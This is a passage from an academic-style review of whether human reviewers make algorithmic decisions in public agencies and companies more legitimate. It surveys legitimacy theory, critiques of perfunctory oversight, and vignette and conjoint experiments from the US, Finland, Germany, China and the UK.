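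One argument against basing legitimacy on accuracy and fairness follows Lazar in asking three questions about power: who holds it, how they use it, and for what ends. Accuracy, fairness and efficiency concern how people use power, whereas legitimacy concerns who may hold it. In the argument's example, someone is a much better investor than an impulsive friend, cares about the friend, and would manage the money scrupulously, but none of this entitles the investor to take over the friend's finances.

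Good ends can sometimes justify using power that nobody authorised. The apartheid government of South Africa was illegitimate, but preventing murder was reason enough to let it enforce its law against murder. Doing so did not make the government legitimate. A benefits agency might be in a similar position if its authority to score claimants with software is doubtful but families would go hungry if it stopped. It could be right to keep the software running for now, but the agency would still have to settle whether it was entitled to use it.

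Stone and Mittelstadt are concerned with automated systems that give power to someone new or change the power someone already has. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk posed by criminal defendants. By relying on it, courts let its maker, Northpointe, influence detention decisions that had belonged to the state. Stone and Mittelstadt do not think that every automated system needs fresh authorisation. An insurer with a legal right to set premiums may already be entitled to set them with software.

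Stone and Mittelstadt then examine three possible sources of authority. The first is consent, which must be informed and voluntary. People often do not know that software is assessing them, and many would not understand the software if they did. They also often lack a reasonable alternative. A defendant cannot choose another court, every lender may use similar software, and the one school without algorithmic admissions may be too far away. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so they are the most likely to face systems they never validly agreed to. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best give authority to low-stakes systems.

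Public reason, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls, does somewhat better. For Rawls, power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Citizens must be able to justify those essentials using shared beliefs and methods of reasoning, rather than a particular religious or moral doctrine. Binns has suggested using public reason to settle disputes between those who run algorithms and those subject to them. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that shared reasons soon become insufficient as questions get more detailed. Reasonable people disagree, for example, about how many harmless defendants a court may detain to avoid releasing one who will reoffend. Rawls limited public reason to constitutional essentials on much the same grounds. Public reason might still work for systems so influential that they form part of society's basic structure, or for a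 group with many beliefs in common, such as a profession.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which rests on each citizen having equal influence over who holds power and what limits apply to it. Voters can choose representatives with clear policies, remove them at elections and contest their decisions, without voting on individual models. Parliaments could authorise and restrict automated systems without understanding the code, just as they authorise and restrict insurance companies without setting anybody's premium. The most serious difficulty is that wealth and education give some citizens more influence than others. Stone and Mittelstadt answer that legitimacy comes in degrees, so an imperfect democracy can confer some of it. They do not say how imperfect a democracy can be before it confers none.

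If this account is right, a reviewer cannot supply authority that the agency never had. Suppose no legislature allowed an agency to score its claimants for suspicion. An official who signs each refusal does not make the scoring authorized, because her own authority comes from the same agency.

The best reply is that a reviewer can stop existing authority from passing to someone else. If a statute gives a decision to an official and she really makes it, the software's output is only advice, and power stays where the legislature put it. This is a good reason for human review, but it covers only the choices the reviewer can change. In the COMPAS case, judges still made the rulings, yet Stone and Mittelstadt think Northpointe gained power. The official who examines a flagged Universal Credit advance can pay it, but presumably has no say over the risk threshold used to flag it.

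Huq shares the worry that software concentrates power in the state and large companies, but thinks it would take "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct this imbalance by each demanding a human decision. Limits on who may build and use these systems would address the imbalance more directly.

### Review as cover for a bad system

Some critics think human review can protect a system that should not be in use. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight, so the policies create a false sense of security that makes it easier to adopt a faulty tool. When critics attack the tool, the agency and the vendor can point out that a human had the final say.

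*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, describes a more general version of this problem. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, funders and professions expect them. These structures bring support and resources whether or not they help with the work. If a structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation can keep it on paper and let the work go on separately, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers then avoid inspecting the work too closely, and everyone assumes in good faith that everyone else is doing their job. Goals also become vaguer; a hospital, for example, aims to treat patients rather than cure them. A decoupled system of human review would carefully count the decisions a person had signed without tracking how many they had wrongly approved.

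AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that could easily end up this way. The state's employment department wanted to cut the time to rule on unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. Software would read the hearing transcript and the documents, then recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee who agreed would sign and issue the decision. If the referee disagreed, they would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy. The investigations may well be meant to improve the software, but a referee with many cases will notice that disagreeing takes more work than signing and attracts attention from above.

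Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, a paper about delegating work to AI agents, points out that someone who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires only approval. An explanation from the software may not help, because in experiments cited by Lumbroso, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. European data protection law has a related weakness. According to Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, it entitles people to human intervention but does not specify how to judge the quality of the review.

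Defenders of human review can answer that these objections apply only to bad review, and that good review can be distinguished from bad. Lumbroso proposes that every consequential decision state the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. For example, a Nevada referee who refused a claim because the worker had resigned might add that a dismissal letter would have changed the result, and another official could then check the file for one. Lumbroso uses felony sentencing in Virginia to show what can happen without such a record. Judges there departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways, but they did not have to record their grounds in a form that others could assess, and the pattern came to light only in a later statistical study. The positive evidence for the proposal is thin, consisting mainly of Lumbroso's own projects,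 which the paper presents as illustrations and not as controlled evidence.

Green's remedy applies earlier, before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then review both justifications, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. This would address the problems of both authority and empty review, although it would be a heavy burden for a small agency with a modest piece of software.

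An appeals office that exists mostly for show may still have some use. Stone and Mittelstadt cite Meyer and Rowan for the point that the need to look legitimate can push institutions to behave better. The office at least gives claimants and journalists a promise to hold the agency to. This is a reason to try reforming such an office before abolishing it, but not a reason to set one up.

### Measurement, delay and jobs

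An agency can usually audit a sample of cases to find out whether it has reduced its errors, but it is much less clear how it would find out whether it had become more legitimate. Surveys can track perceived legitimacy, but people's views may change as they get used to a technology. Volokh gives the example of in vitro fertilisation. In a 1969 poll, 26 percent of Americans approved of it and 62 percent disapproved. In another poll in 1978, 60 percent were in favour and 28 percent against. People who tell a survey that they dislike automated judges might likewise be reacting to something unfamiliar. Surveys cannot measure normative legitimacy at all, and philosophers disagree about its conditions. An official who dislikes a new system can therefore claim that it lacks legitimacy, and the claim is hard to disprove.

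Some of the people who argue for human judgement have jobs at stake, though they may be sincere and even right. Volokh expects lawyers to resist software that writes legal briefs, and notes that their control of state bars gives them considerable power to suppress competition. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgement over technological assessment. Huq also mentions a California judge who warned, when the state proposed replacing money bail with a risk tool, that technology could not replace judicial experience.

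Delay and poor performance can harm the people whose trust an institution wants to keep. Huq reports that in 2018, under community pressure, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human decisions, which had a far lower hit rate. Residents had good reason to distrust their officials after the city's water crisis, and a statistical model that chose which houses to check could not have been reassuring. But a lower hit rate means more digging for each bad pipe found, so some residents presumably waited longer for safe water.

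Some agencies take years to reach a decision, and Coglianese suggests in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, that many of the people waiting might prefer a fast automated one. eBay settles disputes with an automated tool, and customers who use it are apparently more likely to return than customers who never have a dispute. This comparison may overstate the tool's benefit, because frequent traders are more likely both to have disputes and to come back. Still, it is some evidence that people do not always want a human to decide.

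Performance is not always easy to measure either, as Lazar's point about predictions that nobody can verify suggests. Self-interest does not make an argument unsound, and it exists on both sides. Volokh thinks the lawyers will eventually lose to large companies tired of paying legal fees, and those companies are no less self-interested than the lawyers.

A more practical safeguard is to require anyone who appeals to legitimacy to say what would satisfy them and what it would cost. They could ask for a statute authorising the system, a published set of rules, or a right of appeal with a deadline. The nurses' union, for instance, could say whether a right to ask for a nurse's opinion would be enough. If an objector rejects every arrangement except one that keeps all the current jobs, they are probably objecting to the job losses rather than to a lack of legitimacy.

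### When systems outperform reviewers

Volokh suggests a simple test of whether human editing still makes AI-written legal briefs more persuasive. A panel compares edited and unedited briefs without knowing which is which. If the panel finds them equally persuasive, the editing may no longer be worth paying for.

Reviewers who change decisions can go from useful to harmful even if their skill does not decline. Suppose reviewers correct 80 percent of the wrong decisions they see and wrongly change 1 percent of the right ones, a much better record than in the earlier 10,000-decision example.

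| Wrong decisions per 10,000 before review | Corrected by reviewers | Spoiled by reviewers | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 95 | 195 |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 119 |

At these rates, review reduces errors only while the software gets more than about 1.2 percent of cases wrong. The calculation also assumes that the errors remaining in a better system are as easy to spot as the old ones, which seems optimistic.

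Reviewers' skills may decline too. *The "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence* (2026) describes an English judge, Birss, who asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law and put the answer in a judgment. Birss could vouch for the summary because he had been about to write much the same paragraph. A judge who had always relied on such summaries would find it harder to vouch for one. Volokh notes that if AI entirely replaces junior lawyers, then some decades later there may be nobody left who can edit its legal work.

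Even if legitimacy is not a separate goal, one operational reason to keep people involved remains. A single program might decide most of the cases in a jurisdiction, so an attacker would gain far more by hacking it than by bribing one judge, and a hidden flaw could affect thousands of people before anyone noticed. These risks are a reason to have experts who can audit the program and shut it down, rather than a person who signs off on every file.

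The case for reviewing individual decisions then has to rest on legitimacy alone, and be strong enough to justify some extra errors. In the second row of the table, the agency would have to explain to 99 people why it let a reviewer replace a correct decision with a wrong one. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* uses baseball to test whether any reasonable objection remains once everyone concerned accepts that the machine is more accurate. Automated umpires have called balls and strikes in the top tier of the minor leagues. Baseball is a favourable case for automation, however, because the strike zone has a definition and nobody doubts that a league may choose its own umpires. Both conditions hold less clearly when a state scores its citizens on how likely they are to commit fraud or be dangerous.

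Even if the software almost never made a mistake, decisions of that kind would still need authorisation, a way to contest errors and somebody to answer for the system. Role-reversibility would also remain a reason for human review, for those who think that a judge should be someone who could one day be judged. Public preference is a less reliable basis. Coglianese expects that people may eventually demand a right to machine decisions where these are better, and an agency that had kept reviewers only because the public liked them would then have no reason to keep them.

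## Experiments that add or remove a human reviewer

Researchers test whether human review improves the public's opinion of automated decisions by asking people to rate similar decisions, described with and without a human involved. In most of these experiments, people rate an automated decision higher when a person has some control over it, but the gain is often modest. In two studies, involving a human lowered the rating.

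### How a vignette experiment works

The usual method is a vignette experiment, in which people rate short descriptions of invented decisions. A computer assembles each description from randomly chosen parts. Waldman and Martin varied the type of decision, the source of the data, the error rate, and how the organisation governed the system. In one version, a program decides which services patients receive under Medicare or Medicaid, the American public health insurance schemes, using data collected for that purpose. It wrongly denies care 10 percent of the time, and the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision". Another version might keep the program and the data but raise the error rate to 40 percent and leave out the professional.

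Respondents moved a slider to show how strongly they agreed that the decision was legitimate. The slider ran from −100 to +100, though they could not see the numbers. Each person rated 30 vignettes in about ten minutes.

Researchers combine the features at random, so vignettes with an overseer are otherwise much like those without one. If the vignettes with an overseer get higher ratings, the mention of the overseer is the likely cause. A regression estimates how many points each feature adds to or subtracts from the rating when the others stay the same. The method also makes it harder for respondents to choose answers that make them look good, because nobody asks them directly whether human oversight matters.

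### Overseers in government

Waldman and Martin asked 294 people to rate 8,820 algorithmic decisions by public bodies, and another 305 people to rate 9,180 similar decisions that humans made alone. The average ratings were:

| Arrangement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, with a professional hired to oversee the decision | 8.94 |
| Algorithm, with notice to citizens that a program decides | −3.86 |
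| Humans decide without an algorithm | −8.72 |
| Algorithm, with neither notice nor oversight | −26.39 |

Only the algorithm with an overseer averaged above zero. Decisions that humans made alone came third, though they should have come first if respondents had valued human involvement purely for its own sake.

The type of data used partly explains this. Human decisions scored 22.76 points lower when they relied on people's online browsing instead of data collected for the purpose, while algorithmic decisions scored only 8.33 points lower. If each type of data appeared in half the vignettes, human decisions based on purpose-collected data averaged roughly 3. If the drop for algorithmic decisions also didn't depend on the governance, an algorithm with notice averaged about 0 with purpose-collected data, and one with an overseer about 13. So humans using suitable data probably scored slightly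 higher than an algorithm with notice, but lower than an algorithm with an overseer.

The −26.39 figure may exaggerate how badly people react to an unreviewed system in ordinary life. In the vignettes behind it, respondents read explicitly that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, which few agencies would say in a refusal letter. Notice without oversight is the fairer comparison, because many agencies notify citizens but provide no oversight.

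In the regression, adding an overseer produced a gain of 11.08 points compared with notice. The gain depended heavily on the decision. It was 18.98 points for parole and 2.34 points, which is not statistically significant, for choosing which potholes to fix. Waldman and Martin had instead predicted that oversight would help less as the stakes rose.

Importance does not fully explain the pattern. In a separate test, 400 people rated how critical each decision was to somebody's life, and health services scored about 67 and police patrols 42. Yet an overseer added more points for police patrols (16.77) than for health services (12.72). Perhaps people especially want a check on the state when it can stop or imprison somebody, but the experiment was not designed to test that.

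### How many errors an overseer offsets

The same ratings show how people weigh an overseer against accuracy. Across all the algorithmic decisions, each additional ten percentage points of error lowered the rating by 10.80 points, while an overseer raised it by 11.08, so an overseer made up for about ten percentage points of error. Respondents would therefore have rated a system with an overseer and a 30 percent error rate about as highly as one with only notice and a 20 percent error rate.

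Waldman and Martin also ran the regression separately for each type of decision, so the calculation can be repeated for each:

| Decision | Gain from an overseer, compared with notice | Cost of ten more percentage points of error | Error offset by an overseer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 2.34 (not significant) | 12.07 | 2 |
| School funding | 8.68 | 10.14 | 9 |
| Health services | 12.72 | 10.26 | 12 |
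| Police patrols | 16.77 | 10.53 | 16 |
| Parole | 18.98 | 11.06 | 17 |

The cost of errors varied little between decisions, and the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly all the variation in the last column comes from how much people valued the overseer.

These are averages over error rates from 10 to 50 percent, and scores fell fastest at the low end. Algorithmic decisions averaged 17.74 at a 10 percent error rate and −0.08 at 20 percent, a fall of almost 18 points, compared with only about 6 points between 40 and 50 percent. If an overseer added the same 11 points at every error rate, adding one offset only about six percentage points of error between 10 and 20 percent. That smaller figure applies to an agency whose system is wrong 10 percent of the time.

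Even so, an agency could look more legitimate after adding human reviewers who led it to treat more claimants wrongly. In the earlier example of 10,000 benefit decisions, reviewing every file raised the number of errors from 500 to 550, or from 5 to 5.5 percent. If the steeper drop in ratings per error also applied below 10 percent, those extra errors would lower the agency's rating by about one point, while the presence of reviewers would raise it by about 11.

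This seems to show that perceived legitimacy does not depend only on performance, since respondents knew the error rate and still gave extra credit for the overseer. But the vignettes gave the error rate before mentioning that the organisation hires a professional, so a respondent could reasonably have assumed that the professional would reduce the errors. In that case, some of the 11 points reflect her expectation of better decisions. A vignette could rule this out by giving the error rate that remains after the professional has checked the decisions.

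It is also unclear what respondents thought the professional did. The description fits someone who approves every case, someone who intervenes only in exceptions, or someone who reads a monthly summary and never sees a claimant's file. Waldman and Martin call the arrangement "human-in-the-loop", but nothing in the vignette shows that it meets the test for that term, which is that the process cannot produce a decision without that person. They also call the overseer a "privacy professional" in their list of vignette features, though not in their printed example.

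The respondents were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and about two in five of those who rated algorithms were aged 25 to 34. Waldman and Martin did not intend the sample to be nationally representative. They wanted to know whether features such as oversight and error affect judgements of legitimacy, and a sample like this is adequate for that purpose. It is much less suitable for estimating how many points an overseer would add to legitimacy ratings among a particular agency's claimants.

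### Overseers and appeals in companies

The same two researchers, Martin and Waldman, got a quite different answer when they asked about companies in *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022). They ran nine surveys about programs that choose online adverts, suggest songs, remove videos, select job applicants or decide insurance claims. They used the same slider and question as before, and the overseer was again a professional hired by the organisation.

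In the survey that described only the decision and how the company governed it, 520 people gave 13,000 ratings. Compared with notice, a human overseer lowered the rating by 6.49 points, an outside audit by 3.01 and an impact assessment by 6.58. Only the chance to appeal to a review board raised it, by 4.54 points. Martin and Waldman had expected stronger governance to raise ratings consistently and describe the result as a surprise. In three further surveys, which added outcomes, dubious reasons or both, the overseer made no significant difference.

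The appeal raised ratings most when the outcome was bad for the person concerned, such as a rejected insurance claim. Ratings of these decisions averaged −4.07 with no mention of governance and 17.89 with an appeal. When the outcome was good, the averages were 33.23 and 35.83, a difference that was not statistically significant, which makes sense because someone who has just got a job has little reason to care whether she could have appealed. The figures with and without an appeal come from different surveys, so the size of the 22-point gap for bad outcomes is less reliable than its direction.

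Some vignettes revealed that the program had relied partly on the person's race. In the basic comparison, these averaged −34.09 without an appeal and −31.94 with one, again not a significant difference. When the program had relied on the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not racist, an appeal raised the average from −21.87 to −13.12. Respondents seem to have thought that a review board could correct an arbitrary decision more easily than a discriminatory one.

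Three things could explain why an overseer helped governments and not companies. People may expect a professional on a company's payroll to protect the company. Mentioning errors may also have mattered, because every vignette about government did so, which gave the overseer an obvious job, while the survey with the 6.49-point loss mentioned none. Finally, respondents in the company surveys sometimes read about an appeal, and an unnamed professional may have looked weak beside it. Nobody has tested these explanations with an experiment that keeps the decisions, errors and safeguards the same and changes only whether a company or an agency is in charge.

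Whatever the reason, the company surveys support the earlier argument for moving reviewers from the first decision to appeals, because appeals were the only form of human involvement that increased legitimacy.

### How much the reviewer does

A professional who "oversees" could be doing almost anything. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, described the division of labour much more exactly. They gave 1,598 American Mechanical Turk workers one of four arrangements:

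- A human analyses the case and decides.
- A computer analyses the case, and a human always does a separate analysis before deciding (high involvement).
- A computer analyses the case, and the decision usually follows it. A human may depart from it but only sometimes does a separate analysis (low involvement).
- A computer analyses the case and decides, and no human can override it.

Each participant read about the same arrangement in three settings: police searches in areas with a predicted risk of violence, school admissions, and the placement of refugees in towns where they are likely to find work. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7 without learning the outcome of any case.

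| Setting | Human only | High involvement | Low involvement | Computer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police searches | 4.51 | 5.02 | 4.74 | 4.50 |
| School admissions | 5.15 | 5.29 | 4.86 | 4.70 |
| Refugee placement | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.94 | 4.71 |
| All settings | 4.89 | 5.20 | 4.84 | 4.64 |

High human involvement was rated fairest in every setting, although in school admissions its lead over the human-only procedure was not significant. All four arrangements scored above the midpoint of 4, so participants did not consider even the computer-only procedure clearly unfair. The best and worst scores differed by 0.56 points, less than a tenth of the scale.

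The score for low involvement is more worrying. In that condition the official usually goes along with the computer without studying the case, which is close to the empty review that Green and others criticise. Participants read this in the vignette, yet still rated the procedure about as fair as one in which a human did all the work, and slightly but significantly fairer than one with no human. The possibility that somebody might look at the case raised the rating by 0.20 points, and high involvement raised it by a further 0.36. People therefore did notice whether the official did the work, but an agency could get part of the benefit without the official doing it.

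Hermstrüwer and Langenbach also asked participants how accurate they thought each procedure was, which helps to separate legitimacy from performance. Participants expected high involvement to be the most accurate, and this explained much of its lead over the human-only procedure. Perceived accuracy did not explain the low score of the computer-only procedure. Participants thought a computer was about as accurate as a human but less fair, and the fairness gap was almost unchanged when the researchers held perceived accuracy constant.

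This is the best evidence in these experiments that people want a human for some reason other than fewer mistakes. It is not conclusive, because each participant rated accuracy immediately after fairness, and people who have just called a procedure fair may be inclined to call it accurate too. But that would tend to make accuracy seem more important than it is, so it probably doesn't explain why the dislike of the computer-only procedure remained.

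In some settings, people may react merely to being told that a human is still involved. *The importance of the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop"* describes an online experiment that Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo ran in Japan on the use of AI to draw up care plans. Aoki concluded that the assurance matters, but the study was about public trust in AI, not legitimacy. Such an assurance is also easy to give, and the same words could describe either high or low human involvement.

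*Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports randomised experiments on child protection in Finland, with 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens. Both groups considered automated decision-making more legitimate when officials kept some discretion and when the authority was open about its algorithm. Unlike the Mechanical Turk results, the citizen results can be generalised to a whole population, and they concern a decision that is very serious for a family.

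The effects were larger among the administrators. *AI in the Public Eye*, a conference paper from the same line of research, reports that before surveying citizens, the researchers had expected disclosure to matter more to the public. The paper also describes an earlier experiment with 932 Finnish civil servants, in which disclosure and human involvement both raised legitimacy considerably. That experiment may overlap with the one on 842 administrators, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmations.

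Administrators may value discretion more because they have seen cases that no form could cover, or because they would lose part of their own role without it. Either way, an agency that consults only its senior staff is likely to overestimate how much reviewers matter to everyone else.

### Human decisions compared with AI-supported ones

Some experiments add AI to a process that people run. Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis?*, asked 1,205 people in Germany about two ways of choosing sites for wind turbines. In one, a citizens' council selected the areas. In the other, an AI system proposed them using technical data and information on local residents and their acceptance of wind power. A regional authority had to approve the choice in both.

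Participants rated the process on five-point scales for input, throughput and output legitimacy. The human process scored higher only on input legitimacy, by 0.23 points. This scale covered whether people like the respondent could influence the decision. On fairness and the other measures of throughput legitimacy, the estimated difference was 0.01 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.09 to 0.11. A large difference in either direction is therefore unlikely. For output legitimacy, the experiment also found no significant difference in whether participants expected the process to achieve its goals or in whether they accepted the decision.

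Even the citizens' council's small lead on input legitimacy may have little to do with AI. A council lets residents argue in person, while the AI process only fed data about them into a model, so it is surprising that the lead was not larger. Lünich and colleagues point out that Germany does not routinely use such councils for planning, so ordinary officials might have had a smaller lead or none.

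Half the participants also read a statement by the German economy minister that presented energy as a weapon and a matter of national security. This did not noticeably change how they rated either process. Existing attitudes to wind power mattered far more. A one-point difference in attitude went with a difference of 0.88 points in acceptance of the decision, while the choice between the council and AI had no detectable effect on acceptance.

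People made the final decision in both versions of the experiment, so this result is not evidence that human review does not matter. It shows that adding AI to a process may reduce its legitimacy only a little if a human authority still has to approve the decision. That agrees with the American fairness study, where high human involvement did at least as well as a human working alone.

### When an official makes it worse

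In China, adding a human had the opposite effect. During the pandemic, the authorities used an app called Health Code to assess each person's risk of infection and help decide who had to quarantine. Officials could also intervene in the result. *Power in the Loop*, a 2026 conference paper, examines how people judged a quarantine order when they were confident they were not at risk. Some respondents read that a big-data model alone had made the decision, while others read that officials and the algorithm had both been involved in the final decision.

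People were less likely to call the order reasonable when officials were involved. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for respondents' trust in their local and central governments, so general distrust of the state does not fully explain it.

The pattern varied with people's social position. Ethnic minorities, women and people with rural household registration (which restricts access to many city services) were more likely than others to consider the fully automated system more legitimate. Communist Party members tended to favour human involvement. *Power in the Loop* suggests that disadvantaged groups expected officials to discriminate against them, while Party members had connections that let them benefit from an official's flexibility.

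People in China had some reason to worry about officials' discretion. In June 2022, the political scientist Patricia Thornton writes, the authorities in Zhengzhou switched residents' health codes, which confirmed suspicions that local officials could use the system to stifle dissent. The system would have been safer in that case if no one could change its output. One resident, whose code was wrongly changed for three days, filed a petition against the provincial health committee. Even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could threaten the legitimacy of the government's pandemic measures.

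### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement makes sense if people judge a reviewer by how they expect that person to use the power to change a decision. A reviewer can correct a mistake that would have hurt a claimant, but can also refuse her claim out of prejudice or to protect an employer. Finnish citizens may expect child protection staff mostly to correct mistakes, while a rural migrant in China may expect a reviewer to refuse claims unfairly.

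This would also explain the low score for human police officers in the American fairness study. Participants rated a human alone above a computer alone in school admissions and refugee placement, but rated the two equally in policing. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach link this to a loss of trust in the police after repeated abuses, including the murder of George Floyd. They also cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested few Black people worked in the local force. Discretion can therefore reduce legitimacy in a democracy too, at least among people who expect it to be used against them.

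In the police results, high human involvement still scored about half a point above the computer-only procedure, so the results do not mean that people want no human at all. Participants seemed to like having an officer and a computer that could each limit the other's mistakes. An agency with a poor record may benefit from putting the software's recommendation on file, so that an official who departs from it has to explain why.

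A different explanation for the Chinese result concerns errors that survive review. Every respondent was considering an order she was sure was wrong. An official who was involved had a chance to correct the mistake and let it stand, which is arguably worse than software making it with nobody noticing. People apparently forgive a person less readily than a program, and Waldman and Martin found a similar pattern in America. Each additional ten percentage points of error lowered ratings of human decisions by 14.84 points and ratings of algorithmic ones by 10.80.

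By this explanation, a reviewer raises legitimacy while people expect her to catch errors and lowers it once they know she missed one. Both explanations may be true, though the differences between social groups in China favour the one about discrimination. An experiment could test them by telling people in a democracy that an official had approved a wrong decision about them. If their ratings fell as ratings did in China, authoritarian government would not be the main cause of the drop.

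People may be able to get some of what they want from a reviewer without having one. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, surveyed 4,250 people in Germany, with quotas to match the population by age, sex and education. Participants read about a refugee's request to move, an application for a daycare place and an application to a master's programme. Either a human or an automated system had made the decision. It came with no explanation, an empty reference to the "applicable regulations", a statement of the general rule, or individual reasons, which gave either the facts that had led to the decision or the facts that would have changed it.

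Overall, people thought the human decisions were fairer. Giving individual reasons made both kinds of decision seem fairer, but it helped the automated ones more, so the gap shrank and in some cases effectively closed. Part of the preference for a human may therefore be a wish to know that somebody, or something, has considered one's own circumstances. Binns thinks only a human can meaningfully do that, but individual reasons at least partly satisfied the German participants even when the decision was automated.

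Reasons cannot replace everything a reviewer does. A parent who can see that the file has the wrong address gains little from an explanation of why the daycare centre refused her child, unless somebody can correct the file. The company surveys suggest that she would value an appeal for that purpose. No experiment here gave some people individual reasons, others an appeal and others both, so it remains uncertain how much an appeal would add to good reasons.

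Researchers also measured different things: legitimacy with a single slider, fairness with a seven-point scale, input, throughput and output legitimacy with separate sets of questions, and, in Aoki's case, trust. In China, researchers defined legitimacy through people's willingness to express discontent. Averaging these findings into one number for the effect of human review would be a mistake, because a person might call a procedure fair and still complain about the outcome.

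### What ratings of invented cases cannot show

Vignettes test only how people respond to the review described to them. Participants who read about the low-involvement arrangement knew that the official seldom studied the case, but a real claimant who is told that "a member of staff has reviewed your application" cannot tell whether the review took an hour or four seconds. High ratings therefore give a dishonest agency a reason to advertise reviewers who do very little.

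The ratings also come from people with nothing at stake, such as participants judging a stranger's parole. The Chinese study comes closer to personal experience because it asked people to judge orders they believed were mistaken, and it is also the study in which officials lowered legitimacy most clearly. That may be a coincidence, but it is a reason to doubt that people who have lost a benefit would feel the same way about the reviewer as the Mechanical Turk workers did.

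Hermstrüwer and Langenbach defend the method by citing tests in which vignette studies predicted real behaviour remarkably well. Those tests support the method in general, but they do not show that an extra 11 points on a slider, or a third of a point on a fairness scale, would lead anyone to appeal less, keep using a service or obey a decision they dislike. An agency could test this by introducing reviewers in randomly chosen offices first and counting complaints, appeals and repeat applications in every office.

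Repetition may exaggerate some effects. A person who rates 30 near-identical vignettes soon notices that only some include an overseer, and may start to base their ratings on that difference. Repetition cannot fully explain the preference for human involvement, because participants in the American fairness study each saw only one arrangement and still preferred high involvement. It is a stronger reason to doubt the exact size of the error offset than to doubt the preference itself.

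The results may also become outdated quickly. Lünich and colleagues finished their fieldwork in August 2022, and both of Waldman and Martin's studies appeared earlier that year, before the release of ChatGPT. Many of their respondents had probably never knowingly asked a computer for advice on anything important. People could become more accepting with familiarity, as they did with in vitro fertilisation, or more hostile after bad experiences.

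Participants in these experiments also didn't have to give anything up to get a reviewer. Adding one did not lengthen the wait for a decision or take money from the benefits budget. When a survey makes people choose between a human reviewer and a faster or more accurate decision, some of those who rated the reviewer highly may choose to go without one.

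## Surveys that set human review against speed, accuracy and control

Several research teams have asked people to choose between whole systems, each with advantages and drawbacks. People who would give up human review for fewer errors or a shorter wait are judging the systems largely by performance, while those who would accept more errors to keep it also want something besides performance.

### Choosing between permit systems

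These surveys usually use a conjoint experiment. Like a vignette experiment, it combines features at random, but respondents see two systems side by side and choose one. An effect of 0.10 means that a feature raises the probability of choosing a system by ten percentage points.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran such an experiment with 2,143 people in the UK in December 2019. Everyone compared systems for deciding work visas. They then compared systems for residents' parking permits, under a policy that gave council officials either little discretion or a lot. An algorithm made at least a quarter of the decision in every system. Some of the effects were:

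| Change to the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans make 75 percent of the decision instead of none | +0.04 | +0.03 | +0.01 |
| The algorithm is 99 percent accurate instead of 80 percent | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.11 |
| An application costs £100 instead of £10 | −0.08 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Nobody can appeal | −0.09 | −0.11 | −0.12 |

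Human involvement helped a little with visas, but its effect with parking was marginal or not significant. Raising the accuracy of a visa system from 80 to 90 percent added 0.08, so having humans make most of the decision had roughly the same effect as raising accuracy by five percentage points. Horvath and colleagues suggest that citizens may see legitimacy more in terms of accurate and cost-effective results. In a University of Exeter statement, *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*, Horvath said that people who get working technology "are willing to forgo heavy human supervision".

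That conclusion is reasonable for parking permits, but the experiment probably understates how much people want a human involved. Even the descriptions of systems with no human involvement included the words "an administrator processes the application" before stating that the algorithm made 100 percent of the decision, so respondents never had to imagine a system with no official in it. They also cared a good deal about appeals. Under the high-discretion parking policy, losing the option to appeal mattered about as much as a drop in accuracy from 99 to 80 percent.

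Two other experiments also found that results mattered more to people than the type of decision-maker or the fairness of the errors. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, asked roughly 9,000 people to choose who should decide on bank loans or pretrial release. Respondents cared most about efficiency, meaning low rates of default or crime, and least about the gap between the error rates for white and minority applicants or defendants.

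*Artificial fairness?* reports an experiment on police decisions with about 640 participants. On a standardised scale, participants rated human decisions 0.31 points more trustworthy than algorithmic ones, while a successful outcome added 0.46 points. The preference for a human came almost entirely from decisions about areas, where the difference was about 0.60. For decisions about individuals it was 0.02, which is odd if people mainly want a human to consider their personal circumstances.

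### Whether people want an appeal only to correct errors

People may prefer humans or appeals for the sake of accuracy, because both might correct mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) test this in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* If people value an appeal only because it corrects errors, they should value it more when errors are common.

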